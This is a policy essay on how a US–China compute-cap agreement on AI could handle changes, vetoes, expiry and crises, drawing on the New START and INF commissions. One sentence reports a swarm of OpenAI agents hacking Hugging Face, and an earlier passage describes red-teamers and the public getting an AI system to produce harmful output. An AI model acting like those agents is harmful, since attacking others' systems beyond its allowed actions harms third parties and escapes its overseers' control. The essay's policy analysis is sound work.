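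**Emergency changes** are for surprises that can't wait for a review. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the director-general's emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council confirms them. If someone published a method that cut training compute twentyfold, such a rule would let the director-general lower the cap from 10^24 to 5 × 10^22 FLOP the same day. The change would have to cover training runs already under way, because 1,000 H100s can complete 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. If the alarm proved false, the change would delay developers by a month.

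A commission has no director-general, so the agreement would have to let either commissioner make the change. Each might be allowed to lower the cap once a year by no more than a factor of ten, though a twentyfold breakthrough would then need a further cut by agreement. The power should only allow tightening, because the governments could easily reverse a cut that proved unnecessary but could not be sure of getting back a model trained during a month of looser rules.

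### Who gains, and what a veto protects

When two governments must agree on every change, the one that prefers the existing rule can block any change. With a fixed cap, this favours the side that wants more powerful models, because better algorithms make such models possible under the same cap.

| Tool | What happens if the two sides disagree | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | the number stays and its effect weakens | the side that wants more capable models |
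| Capability test | the old test stays in use | developers that have learned to get around it |
| Automatic formula | the cap keeps falling | the side that wants tighter limits |
| Scheduled review | the old rule continues, unless it expires | depends on what follows a failed review |
| Emergency change | the change lapses after 30 days | the side that preferred the old cap |

The same change could also benefit the two countries differently, although what follows is an inference. The United States has more advanced chips, and a low cap would make its extra chips less useful for training, so China might prefer a lower cap. But American developers could keep using the models they had already trained, while Chinese developers would find it harder to catch up by training larger ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) takes the American lead to be about seven months.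 Beijing might suspect that any cut in the cap proposed soon after an American release was meant to preserve that lead.

A capability limit set above the best existing models could let Chinese developers catch up, because American developers would reach it first and have to stop. A formula based on published research would favour whichever country had the better secret algorithms, since its developers could do more within the same cap than published methods would allow.

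To make a veto less useful, the agreement could cut the cap threefold each year unless both commissioners agreed to keep or raise it. A government that wanted looser limits would then have to persuade the other instead of waiting. A threefold cut is cautious. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, the cap would still loosen in effect by a factor of about 3.3 a year. But a steeper cut would carry more risk of banning harmless models by mistake, and it might drive one of the governments out of the agreement.

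In a small-group agreement, members other than the United States and China could have the right to comment on a proposed change within a fixed period, but not to block it.

### Expiry and exit

An AI agreement might also need to be loosened or ended, for instance if researchers found a reliable way to make powerful models safe. Finke surveyed earlier treaties, including START I and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. Their terms for ending mainly covered how a state could withdraw before then.

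Such conditions are hard to write. Finke describes a study in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that promised to raise the cap once a system survived the first test would have raised it too early. A record free of AI incidents would also be weak evidence that raising the cap is safe, because it would come from models trained under the restrictions. And someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an incident deliberately.

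Finke would therefore have the agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not accept them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This avoids a hasty definition of safety, but a government that wanted the limits to end could veto every proposal and then refuse the extension.

The five-year term would also cause problems unless the agreement lowered the cap in the meantime. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell tenfold each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would by the end of the term allow capabilities that now take 10^29 FLOP. The parties would then be debating whether it was safe to relax a limit that had already lost most of its effect. A fixed end date would also give developers a reason to stockpile chips and prepare large training runs for the day after the cap expired.

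Under Finke's proposal, a state could leave earlier if extraordinary events justified it, with four months' notice. START I and the ABM Treaty required six months, and New START three. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, the members would have time to respond. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI.

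If the United States and China faced no such outsider, the danger would be that one of them withdrew from the agreement to get ahead of the other. A developer with 100,000 H100s could complete 10^24 FLOP within six hours of the notice period ending. A longer notice period would give the other government more time to prepare, but it would also give each government longer to suspect the other of starting early. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice of withdrawal. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for every member two years later.

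New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the parties used it in 2021. When the treaty expired in February 2026, its inspection and data rules ended along with its limits. An AI agreement could instead let the cap expire but keep the commission and the duty to report large training runs for another year. Each government could then at least see how quickly the other was scaling up.

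## How commissions stopped working when trust collapsed

New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) last met in October 2021, more than four years before the treaty expired. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission met twice about the missile dispute that ended that treaty, without resolving it. Russia stayed away from the BCC but attended the INF commission, so poor attendance was only part of the problem.

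### New START loses its commission

New START ran fairly smoothly for its first nine years. Each country could make 18 inspections a year. By February 2023 the two had carried out 328 inspections, exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and held 19 BCC meetings, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Lee reported in *U.S. says Russia abruptly postponed resumption of arms control talks* (2022) that they began discussing a restart in mid-2021 but could not agree on one, and that the BCC held its last session that October, four months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

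In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause in inspections. On 8 August it gave notice of an inspection, and within a day Russia exempted all its nuclear facilities. Moscow said American travel and visa restrictions kept Russian inspectors out of the United States, so only the Americans would benefit from a restart. Washington replied that nothing prevented the Russians from travelling, and that the treaty's exemption clause was meant for specific problems at specific sites. Russia, it said, had not named any. Pifer (2023), in *How the war in Ukraine hinders US-Russian nuclear arms control*, thought American officials could have resolved the visa complaints.

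In early November the two governments agreed to hold a BCC session in Cairo, starting on the 29th. The State Department promised that the session would cover only inspections, not Ukraine. Russia called it off the day before. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov cited technical concerns but also said that arms control was not "immune" to world events, as Bugos reported in *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (2022). According to the Arms Control Association, he said the decision was taken "at the political level". A few days later, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said more plainly that it was impossible to discuss strategic stability while ignoring events in Ukraine.

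On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to hold a BCC session within 45 days of the proposed date. The Russian Foreign Ministry rejected both charges on 8 February and complained that Washington had made the matter public after Moscow had explained itself through diplomatic channels (*Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction*, 2023). The ministry also accused the United States of wrongly removing more than 100 weapon systems from the treaty's count. It ruled out concessions, including BCC sessions, until Washington gave up its "hostile policy".

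President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. Before resuming it, he wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and to bring Britain and France into arms control talks (Bugos, *Russia Suspends New START*, 2023). The Russian Foreign Ministry accused Washington of a material breach, meaning one serious enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, and of helping Ukraine attack Russian nuclear bases. But it promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States denied any breach and called the suspension legally invalid.

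Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February. In March the United States proposed an emergency BCC session, which Russia promptly rejected. The United States then withheld its own data update and, from 1 June, stopped sending notifications about the status of its missiles and launchers. It called these steps lawful, reversible countermeasures intended to bring Russia back into compliance. Russia did not return to compliance, and each side now knew less about the other's forces.

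The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows what the United States could no longer verify. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, so two more would have put it over the limit of 1,550. American officials were highly confident that Russia did not go far above the limits in 2024. They thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, but they could not find out. Inspectors had been able to count the warheads on up to ten Russian missiles a year, which satellites could not do. In December 2024 Russia repeated its promise to respect the limits but declined to discuss the American concern.

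In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for at least a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The Russian Foreign Ministry complained in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) that Washington never formally replied. President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that included China. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump, Putin and Xi announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but by December nobody had begun negotiating a successor.

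### The 9M729 missile and the INF Treaty

The INF dispute concerned the 9M729, a cruise missile that Russia began testing in 2008. The treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, starting at a range of 500 kilometres. Each side could keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, and could test those from a fixed launcher on land. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test could be legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. American analysts needed several years to work this out, which is partly why Washington did not raise the matter until May 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

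The United States publicly accused Russia of breaching the INF Treaty in July 2014 but did not call a session of the Special Verification Commission until October 2016. According to Houghton's *Dispute Resolution Over Alleged Russian Breaches of the INF Treaty* (2016), the Obama administration first tried direct contacts between the presidents and other senior officials. The commission had not met since 2003, or since 2000 by the Congressional Research Service's count. Houghton suggests that it fell out of use because the treaty's inspections had ended, as planned, in 2001. Without inspections, the delegates had little routine business to discuss.

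American, Russian, Belarusian, Kazakh and Ukrainian delegations met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November 2016. The U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016) disclosed only that they had discussed compliance. Russia denied violating the treaty and made three accusations of its own, Reif reported in *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (2016). It objected to American missile-defence launchers in Europe that it thought could fire cruise missiles, to the target missiles the United States used in missile-defence tests, and to American armed drones. The two sides made no progress, and Russia evidently deployed the 9M729 missile the following month.

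The second session had an even worse start. On 29 November 2017 an American official named the missile in public for the first time, and on 8 December the United States announced military and economic measures against Russia. Ryabkov warned that the new allegations could "derail" the commission's talks, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Hits Back At U.S. Charges Of INF Treaty Violations* (2017). The commission met anyway, from 12 to 14 December. The delegations agreed that the treaty was still important, and Russia continued to deny that the missile had flown a forbidden distance.

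On 15 January 2019 the two sides met again in Geneva, outside the commission. Russia reportedly offered to display the missile and show that it could not reach the banned range, if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The Americans insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment. Their chief negotiator, Andrea Thompson, argued that inspecting a missile would not confirm how far it could fly. The objection was technically fair, because a cruise missile's range depends on its fuel, weight, altitude and route, so even watching one flight would prove little. But it also meant that Russia could not clear itself without giving up the weapon.

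The White House justified leaving the treaty by citing nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings without result. Only two of those meetings were commission sessions. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019.

### Where the commission failed and where the bargain failed

The BCC failed at one of its own tasks before the war in Ukraine. Russia's complaint about the 100 American weapon systems mainly concerned whether the United States had really converted them, the kind of technical question the commission existed to settle. Both governments valued the treaty enough to extend it in February 2021, but the complaint was still open in 2023, when Russia cited it as one of its grounds for suspending the treaty. The experts of Deep Cuts, an arms control project, observed that a return to full implementation would have let Russia pursue the complaint properly. A better procedure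 for conversions might at least have denied Russia that argument.

The Cairo session failed for a different reason. Moscow objected to American policy on Ukraine, which no arms control delegation could change. The agenda was narrow and the practical obstacles, such as visas, were manageable, but the breakdown in political relations stopped the commission's work. Both governments still said they would respect the treaty's limits for its remaining three years, though without inspections neither could be sure that the other was doing so.

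The INF treaty had become less attractive to both Russia and the United States. In 2007 Sergei Ivanov, then Russia's defence minister, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. In October 2016, three weeks before the commission met, Putin complained that almost all of Russia's neighbours had missiles of the banned range while America's neighbours did not, though he also said Russia should honour the treaty. When Trump announced the US withdrawal in October 2018, he cited China's absence from the treaty as well as the Russian violation.

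The commission might still have done more if the United States had convened it in 2013, before Russia deployed the missile. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in December 2015 that Russia had held off deploying it because the programme had been exposed. An earlier session would have let the two sides go through the test data in private. That would probably have gained some time, but it seems unlikely to have persuaded Russia to abandon a missile it had wanted for years.

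Other cases support this distinction. The Standing Consultative Commission could not settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the ABM Treaty survived because Soviet leaders eventually decided the treaty was worth more than the radar. The Iran deal's commission, by contrast, could not restore the bargain once the United States left.

### Six conditions for failure

The table compares the two treaties and US–China relations in December 2026 on six possible causes of failure. The last column, on US–China relations, is an inference because the two countries have no AI commission.

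| Condition | New START | INF Treaty | US–China relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party no longer values the limits | not clearly, until expiry | yes | no limits exist yet |
| Linkage to a war or another dispute | yes, to Ukraine | not the main cause | yes, to trade and chips |
| Loss of inspections, then data | yes | inspections ended on schedule | nothing yet to lose |
| No duty to meet | no; Russia broke the duty | no; Russia kept it | yes |
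| No way past a refusal | yes | yes | yes |
| Accusations already public | yes, but after the breakdown began | yes | yes |

A commission cannot save limits that a party has decided to escape. It can also fail when a party still professes support for the limits, as Russia did under New START while refusing every means of checking them. A government may want its rival to stay restrained but be unwilling to answer the rival's questions about its own compliance.

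The United States and China have not agreed to any limits on AI, so nobody knows how much either would value them. Trump's wish in September to leave the technology "exactly where it is" suggests that the US government would start with little enthusiasm for limits. The INF Treaty became less attractive to both members as other countries built the missiles it banned. An AI cap could lose support in the same way if a developer in a third country began to catch up. This risk is a reason to consider an agreement among a small group of countries, although each new member brings its own disputes with the others.

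The war in Ukraine was the main reason Russia gave for cancelling the Cairo session, even though the Americans had kept it off the agenda. One side cannot keep two subjects separate if the other wants to link them. The 9M729 dispute did not depend on such a link, since Russia began the tests six years before it seized Crimea.

The United States and China already link AI to other disputes, even though they are not at war. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the same trade negotiators now discuss both chips and AI safety. China could therefore cancel a commission session over a new chip rule, much as Russia cancelled one over Ukraine, and the United States could cancel one over Chinese limits on rare earth exports.

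Export controls could also cause a more direct repeat of the visa dispute. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export. A Chinese inspector might therefore need a licence to examine chips that the agreement allowed them to check. If the licence was late, Beijing could claim, as Moscow did, that an unrelated restriction had made the inspections one-sided.

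The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) worked through the 1970s without inspections, so losing them does not always stop a commission from working. At that time the Soviet Union and the United States were counting silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could see. New START counted warheads inside missiles, which satellites could not see. When inspections stopped, the Americans could no longer check individual missiles, and when the declarations stopped, they also lost the totals to check against.

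The order of events also mattered. The pause of 2020 was mutual and sensible, but it meant the two governments needed a new agreement to restart what had been routine. By the time they tried, one of them had a reason to refuse. Each side could then withhold the data exchange as well.

Satellites cannot see what chips are doing, so AI is closer to the warheads than to the silos. The United States and China have no inspections or regular data exchange on AI, and no earlier declarations to check new observations against. In 2024, by contrast, the Americans could still compare what they saw of Russian forces with twelve years of earlier reports.

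Both New START and the INF Treaty required their members to meet, but neither could compel them to. New START required at least two BCC sessions a year unless both sides agreed otherwise, and a session within 45 days of a proposed date. Russia ignored both rules. The INF Treaty required members to meet whenever one of them asked, and Russia attended. The duty to meet was useful for a government that wanted to appear cooperative, and it gave the United States a clear breach to report when Russia stayed away.

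On AI, the United States and China promised only to hold the November round of their dialogue. They never agreed what should happen if one of them missed it, so neither could call a missed meeting a breach.

Once Russia refused to meet, the United States could publish a finding of noncompliance, withhold information of its own or leave the treaty, but none of these produced an inspection. The INF rules had a similar gap. Houghton points out that the INF Treaty required the parties to meet but set out no procedure for what came next, and a 1988 memorandum covered only matters such as who presided and how to form working groups. Russia could therefore meet its obligation by attending and denying everything.

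The Iran deal's snapback procedure provided a way past a refusal, but using it ended what remained of the deal. Such a procedure can determine what happens after talks fail, but it doesn't make them succeed. The planned US–China incident channel has no public rule for an alert that goes unanswered.

Public accusations did less damage than the Russian complaints suggest. Russia had already barred inspections and cancelled the commission's Cairo meeting before the State Department published its finding of Russian noncompliance in January 2023. Publicity probably hardened positions after that, but it did not start the breakdown.

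Publicity had one benefit in the INF case. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Russia acknowledged the new missile only after the United States published its name. For five years Russian officials had denied wrongdoing and asked for more information, which American intelligence saw as an attempt to learn how the United States had detected the violation. Publication ended the argument about whether the missile existed, but the two sides still disagreed about its range. Russia had also now defended the weapon in public, so giving it up would have been more humiliating. The United States might have done better to use the commission first and name the missile publicly if the talks stalled.

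Accusations of theft are already part of the AI rivalry. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a model on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Unlike copying a model's weights, distillation requires only the answers the model gives to its users.

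These accusations would be harder to manage than the one about the 9M729. The American government chose when to name the Russian missile, but a developer can accuse a foreign competitor at any time, including the week before a commission session. The accusation might also fall outside the agreement. A cap on training compute, for example, would not forbid distillation, so the commission would have no rule to apply. The American delegation would still be under pressure at home to raise it, and the Chinese delegation could use the accusation as a reason not to come.

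## Keeping the channel open during wider crises

A quarrel over Taiwan or chip exports could stop an AI commission's work even if both governments still valued the agreement. Some channels between rivals have outlasted similar quarrels, including one that Russia and the United States still use now that New START has expired.

### The SCC after Afghanistan

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979. On 2 January 1980, President Carter and his advisers reviewed American dealings with Moscow and decided what to cut. Brzezinski (1980) recorded their decisions in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*. They shelved the Senate vote on SALT II, cancelled committee meetings on agriculture and health, and postponed talks on trade and civil aviation. But if asked about other arms control talks, officials were to say that these should proceed.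 Talks on chemical and radiological weapons would continue because they were in the American interest, and talks on a nuclear test ban would continue slowly.

The memorandum does not mention the SCC, which kept meeting in Geneva, even in 1983, when relations were worse still. The U.S. State Department's history of the period covers that year's Soviet "war scare", the NATO nuclear exercise Able Archer in November and the Soviet walkout from the INF negotiations. The Reagan administration then spent 1984 trying to restart arms talks. Meanwhile, Ellis and Starodubov were arguing in the SCC about the technical details of the Krasnoyarsk radar. Gertz lists seven points that Ellis made, including the radar's physical similarities to others that the Soviets had identified as early-warning radars.

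The meetings achieved very little. Everard notes that the commission signed no agreements during Reagan's first term, and blames an unwillingness to use it properly. In one dispute, over whether the Soviet SS-25 missile was a banned new type, the Americans apparently just demanded that the Soviets end the programme, while the Soviets withheld weight data that might have supported their case. By 1985 many in the administration wanted to scrap the commission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*. But it survived, and was available in the 1990s when the two sides needed somewhere to negotiate the line between permitted and banned missile defences.

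### Missile-launch notices after New START

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, its foreign ministry promised to continue these notices, TASS reported.

The promise was briefly in doubt five weeks later, when Ryabkov said on 29 March that Moscow had stopped all exchanges under New START, including warnings of missile tests. The next day he clarified that notices under the 1988 agreement would continue, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023). Russian forces were exercising with mobile missile launchers in Siberia at the time, so an unannounced launch would have been especially alarming.

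The United States did much the same in June, when it stopped sending New START notifications but kept to the 1988 agreement. Ryabkov said Moscow had noted Washington's intention to keep to it, "at least in words", China Daily reported. In August 2026, after New START had ended, the Russian foreign ministry said it still exchanged launch notices with the United States, according to the Russian broadcaster RT. Yet talks on replacing New START had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

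### Two US–China channels and Taiwan

In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cut off its military channels with the United States, including the officers' talks under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (Defense News, *US restarts third set of military to military talks with China*, 2024). The officers had last met in December 2021 (Joint Forces, 2024) and did not meet again until April 2024, 28 months later.

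Military talks resumed only after Biden obtained Xi's agreement in November 2023. The two countries' most senior officers spoke in December. Talks on defence policy followed in January and the maritime talks in April, according to the U.S. Air Force's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. At the maritime talks, officers reviewed particular incidents from recent years, which is fairly close to what a compliance commission does.

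US–China arms control talks, by contrast, stopped after one round. That round, in November 2023, was the two governments' first formal dialogue on the subject in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. On 17 July 2024 China announced that it would hold off on another. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, describes four American arms packages for Taiwan since the November round, worth about $1 billion in total. China's foreign ministry said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). Washington replied that linking the talks to the arms sales undermined strategic stability.

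China continued the maritime talks this time. The next round took place that November, led by an American major general and a Chinese rear admiral, the South China Morning Post reported. Further rounds followed in April and November 2025, despite months of trade tension (Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says*). At the most recent round, in Hawaii in May 2026, the officers reviewed how well both sides were following their rules for safe encounters, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*.

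### What each side stood to lose

The outcomes are on record, but the stakes in this table are inferences.

| Channel | What Washington would lose by stopping | What Moscow or Beijing would lose by stopping | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCC, 1980–1984 | a place to press complaints under a treaty still in force | a treaty that held back American missile defences | kept meeting, settled little |
| Launch notices since 2023 | warning that a Russian launch is only a test | warning that an American launch is only a test | continued |
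| Maritime talks, 2022 | safer patrols near China | less, because Chinese forces seldom patrol near the United States | stopped for about 20 months |
| Arms control talks, 2024 | a chance to ask about China's growing arsenal | very little | stopped after one round |

The launch notices survived the worst crisis of the four, and they are also the channel where the two sides' interests are most alike. A notice is a short message about a launch the other side's satellites will see anyway, and without it a routine test could look like an attack. By contrast, Russia argued during the war that inspections could help Ukraine strike the bases the inspectors visited, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* explains.

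China had the least to lose from ending the arms control talks. The Pentagon estimated in 2022 that China had just over 400 warheads and might have 1,500 by 2035. The Arms Control Association reported these figures, along with an American official's remark that Beijing was reluctant to discuss them. A country with a smaller, growing force has some reason to keep its rival uncertain about that force.

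### Six ways to protect a channel

Russia did not attend the session in Cairo, although the treaty required it to meet within 45 days. Ryabkov first described the session as postponed, and later said "It's just been canceled". The SCC also had to meet at least twice a year, and both sides complied, but they wanted to keep the ABM Treaty anyway. Fixed dates might help more at the end of a crisis than at the start. The maritime talks had no set date for resuming, so somebody had to ask, and it took a meeting of presidents to restart them. If an AI agreement set the commission's sessions for the first Monday of every March and September, a government could resume attending without appearing to give in.

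A neutral venue protects a commission's meetings from either party's visa restrictions. In January 1980 Carter's advisers also told the State Department to reject or delay visas for official visits, case by case, and to tighten controls on Soviet officials' travel. The SCC met in Switzerland, so its sessions did not depend on American visas. A neutral venue is useful because it removes an excuse for staying away, but a government with a real reason can still cancel, as happened with the Cairo meeting. Nor is one always necessary, since the maritime talks have continued in Hawaii and China. A neutral venue also doesn't help inspectors, who have to visit the data centre. They would need visas approved in advance for a named list of people, along with any export licences required to look at the chips.

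The launch notices are the best evidence for keeping urgent messages apart from disputes. They rested on their own agreement, so both governments could stop their New START notifications and still send launch notices. Ryabkov's two statements in March 2023 show how easily even a senior official can mix up notices under different agreements. But a separate line is useless if nobody answers it. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The AI incident channel announced in September should therefore have its own agreement, so that it does not stop whenever the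 wider dialogue does, and a duty to acknowledge messages.

Data exchange can continue for a while after meetings stop. After Russia had blocked inspections and called off the Cairo session, its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said on 1 February 2023 that Russia would keep sending notifications and data. Russia stopped within the month, and the United States later withheld its own data in response. An AI agreement could name a set of data that neither government may withhold as a countermeasure. The set would have to be small, because a government gains more by withholding data when its rival learns more from them.

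A rule against linking the channel to other disputes would be the hardest of these protections to enforce. American officials followed something like it in 1980, when they planned to say that SALT was important whatever the tone of relations with Moscow, though they also decided not to bring SALT II to a vote. Russia and China have both openly linked arms control to other disputes, and a clause forbidding this would probably not have stopped them. When China halted the talks in 2024, its spokesman said they could continue if Washington respected China's "core interests", which no American negotiator could promise on Taiwan. A clause might still give officials who wanted to keep a channel open an argument to use at home.

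Low political rank helps a little. Carter's advisers planned by default to cancel meetings at the level of assistant secretary or above, but not those below it. The officers who lead the maritime talks are junior enough to meet without much attention, which may have helped during the 2025 trade dispute. But China stopped the talks in 2022, and it took Biden and Xi to restart them. Low rank seems to protect meetings when leaders cancel broadly and overlook small ones, but not when they are looking for something to cancel. An AI commission could have commissioners below assistant-secretary rank and name one senior official on each side responsible for restarting suspended work.

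### Whether a channel can be protected at all

Sceptics can argue that all six devices fail to address the reason governments suspend talks, which is to show anger. Suspending talks costs less than sanctions, is much safer than moving ships, and is easy to reverse. On this view, Beijing treated the maritime talks in 2022 and the arms control talks in 2024 as expendable. Carter's advisers made a similar choice when they cancelled the agriculture and health committees. Their harmless subjects did not save those committees and may have made them easier to drop.

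Suspending a channel also sends a stronger signal the more the other side wants that channel. American officials warned publicly for over a year that the lack of military talks could lead to an accidental conflict, according to Defense News. They were probably right, but they were also showing Beijing that the suspension hurt. If the American government described an AI commission as vital to human survival, Beijing would be more tempted to suspend it.

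Critics quoted by Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese site on the South China Sea, attribute part of the maritime agreement's weakness to its being non-binding. That explanation seems doubtful, because New START was binding and Russia still stayed away.

The launch notices are hard for the sceptics to explain, because Russia kept them in 2023 even though it was looking for ways to show its anger. In 2024 China halted the arms control talks because of Taiwan but kept the maritime ones, which suggests that it too was choosing between channels. A small test for AI came on 8 September 2026, when three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and Beijing called the charge groundless. Lim and Kok report that Bessent and He still met twelve days later and discussed AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an incident alert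 system can come before strategic trust and needs only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable.

This evidence is fairly thin. The launch notices concern the danger of nuclear war, and few AI messages will seem as urgent. The maritime talks have continued through a trade dispute since 2024 but have not faced another crisis like the one over Pelosi's visit. The sceptics are probably right about anything that resembles a dialogue, which one side can leave with little harm to itself, but they are less convincing about a short message that both governments would want to receive at the height of a crisis.

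### What should survive a suspension

Notices of upcoming training runs would probably stop during a wider crisis, because a training run is hard to see and threatens nobody that day. Governments have a stronger reason to give notice of a launch, which is visible and could be mistaken for an attack within minutes. The closer AI counterpart to a launch is a system that gets out of control and attacks computers abroad. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the target had been a Chinese bank during a standoff over Taiwan, Beijing could easily have taken it for an American government operation.

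The minimum set below starts from that case. It is an inference from the four channels, and neither government has proposed it.

1. **Urgent warnings.** Each government keeps an office open day and night to send and receive warnings of AI incidents that could harm the other country or look like an attack on it. The receiving office acknowledges each warning within an hour. A warning gives the affected systems and the steps needed to protect them, and does not admit fault.
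2. **Test messages.** The two offices exchange a test message every day, so that both know the line works and that someone is there.
3. **Sealed records.** Each government keeps its register of large data centres and training runs up to date and requires developers to preserve the logs behind it. Once a month it sends the other a hash of the register.
4. **A named contact.** The two executive secretaries may write to each other to correct a false report or arrange a return to normal work.
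5. **The next session.** The commission's fixed dates stay in the calendar, and either side may attend without withdrawing its complaints.
6. **The limits.** Any cap on training stays in force, and so do the cuts already scheduled.

Inspections, compliance questions and talks on new limits would stop. The warning office should have its own agreement, with its own withdrawal clause, so that it could keep operating if the commission ended, as the launch notices continued after New START.

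A government too angry to share its data could still send the monthly hash. The hash would reveal nothing about the register if the sender added a long random number before computing it, because the other side could not then work out the contents by trying likely entries. When relations improved, the sender would hand over the old registers and the random numbers, and the other side could check that nobody had rewritten the registers. This would not prove that the entries were true when officials made them, but inspectors would at least have a fixed account to compare with the developers' logs. The United States has had no comparable record for Russian warheads since 2023.

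Without the scheduled cuts, a party could loosen the cap by suspending meetings. Suppose an AI commission with a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP went 28 months without a meeting, as the maritime talks did. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the cap would by the end allow models as capable as those that needed about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. If it fell tenfold a year, the figure would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
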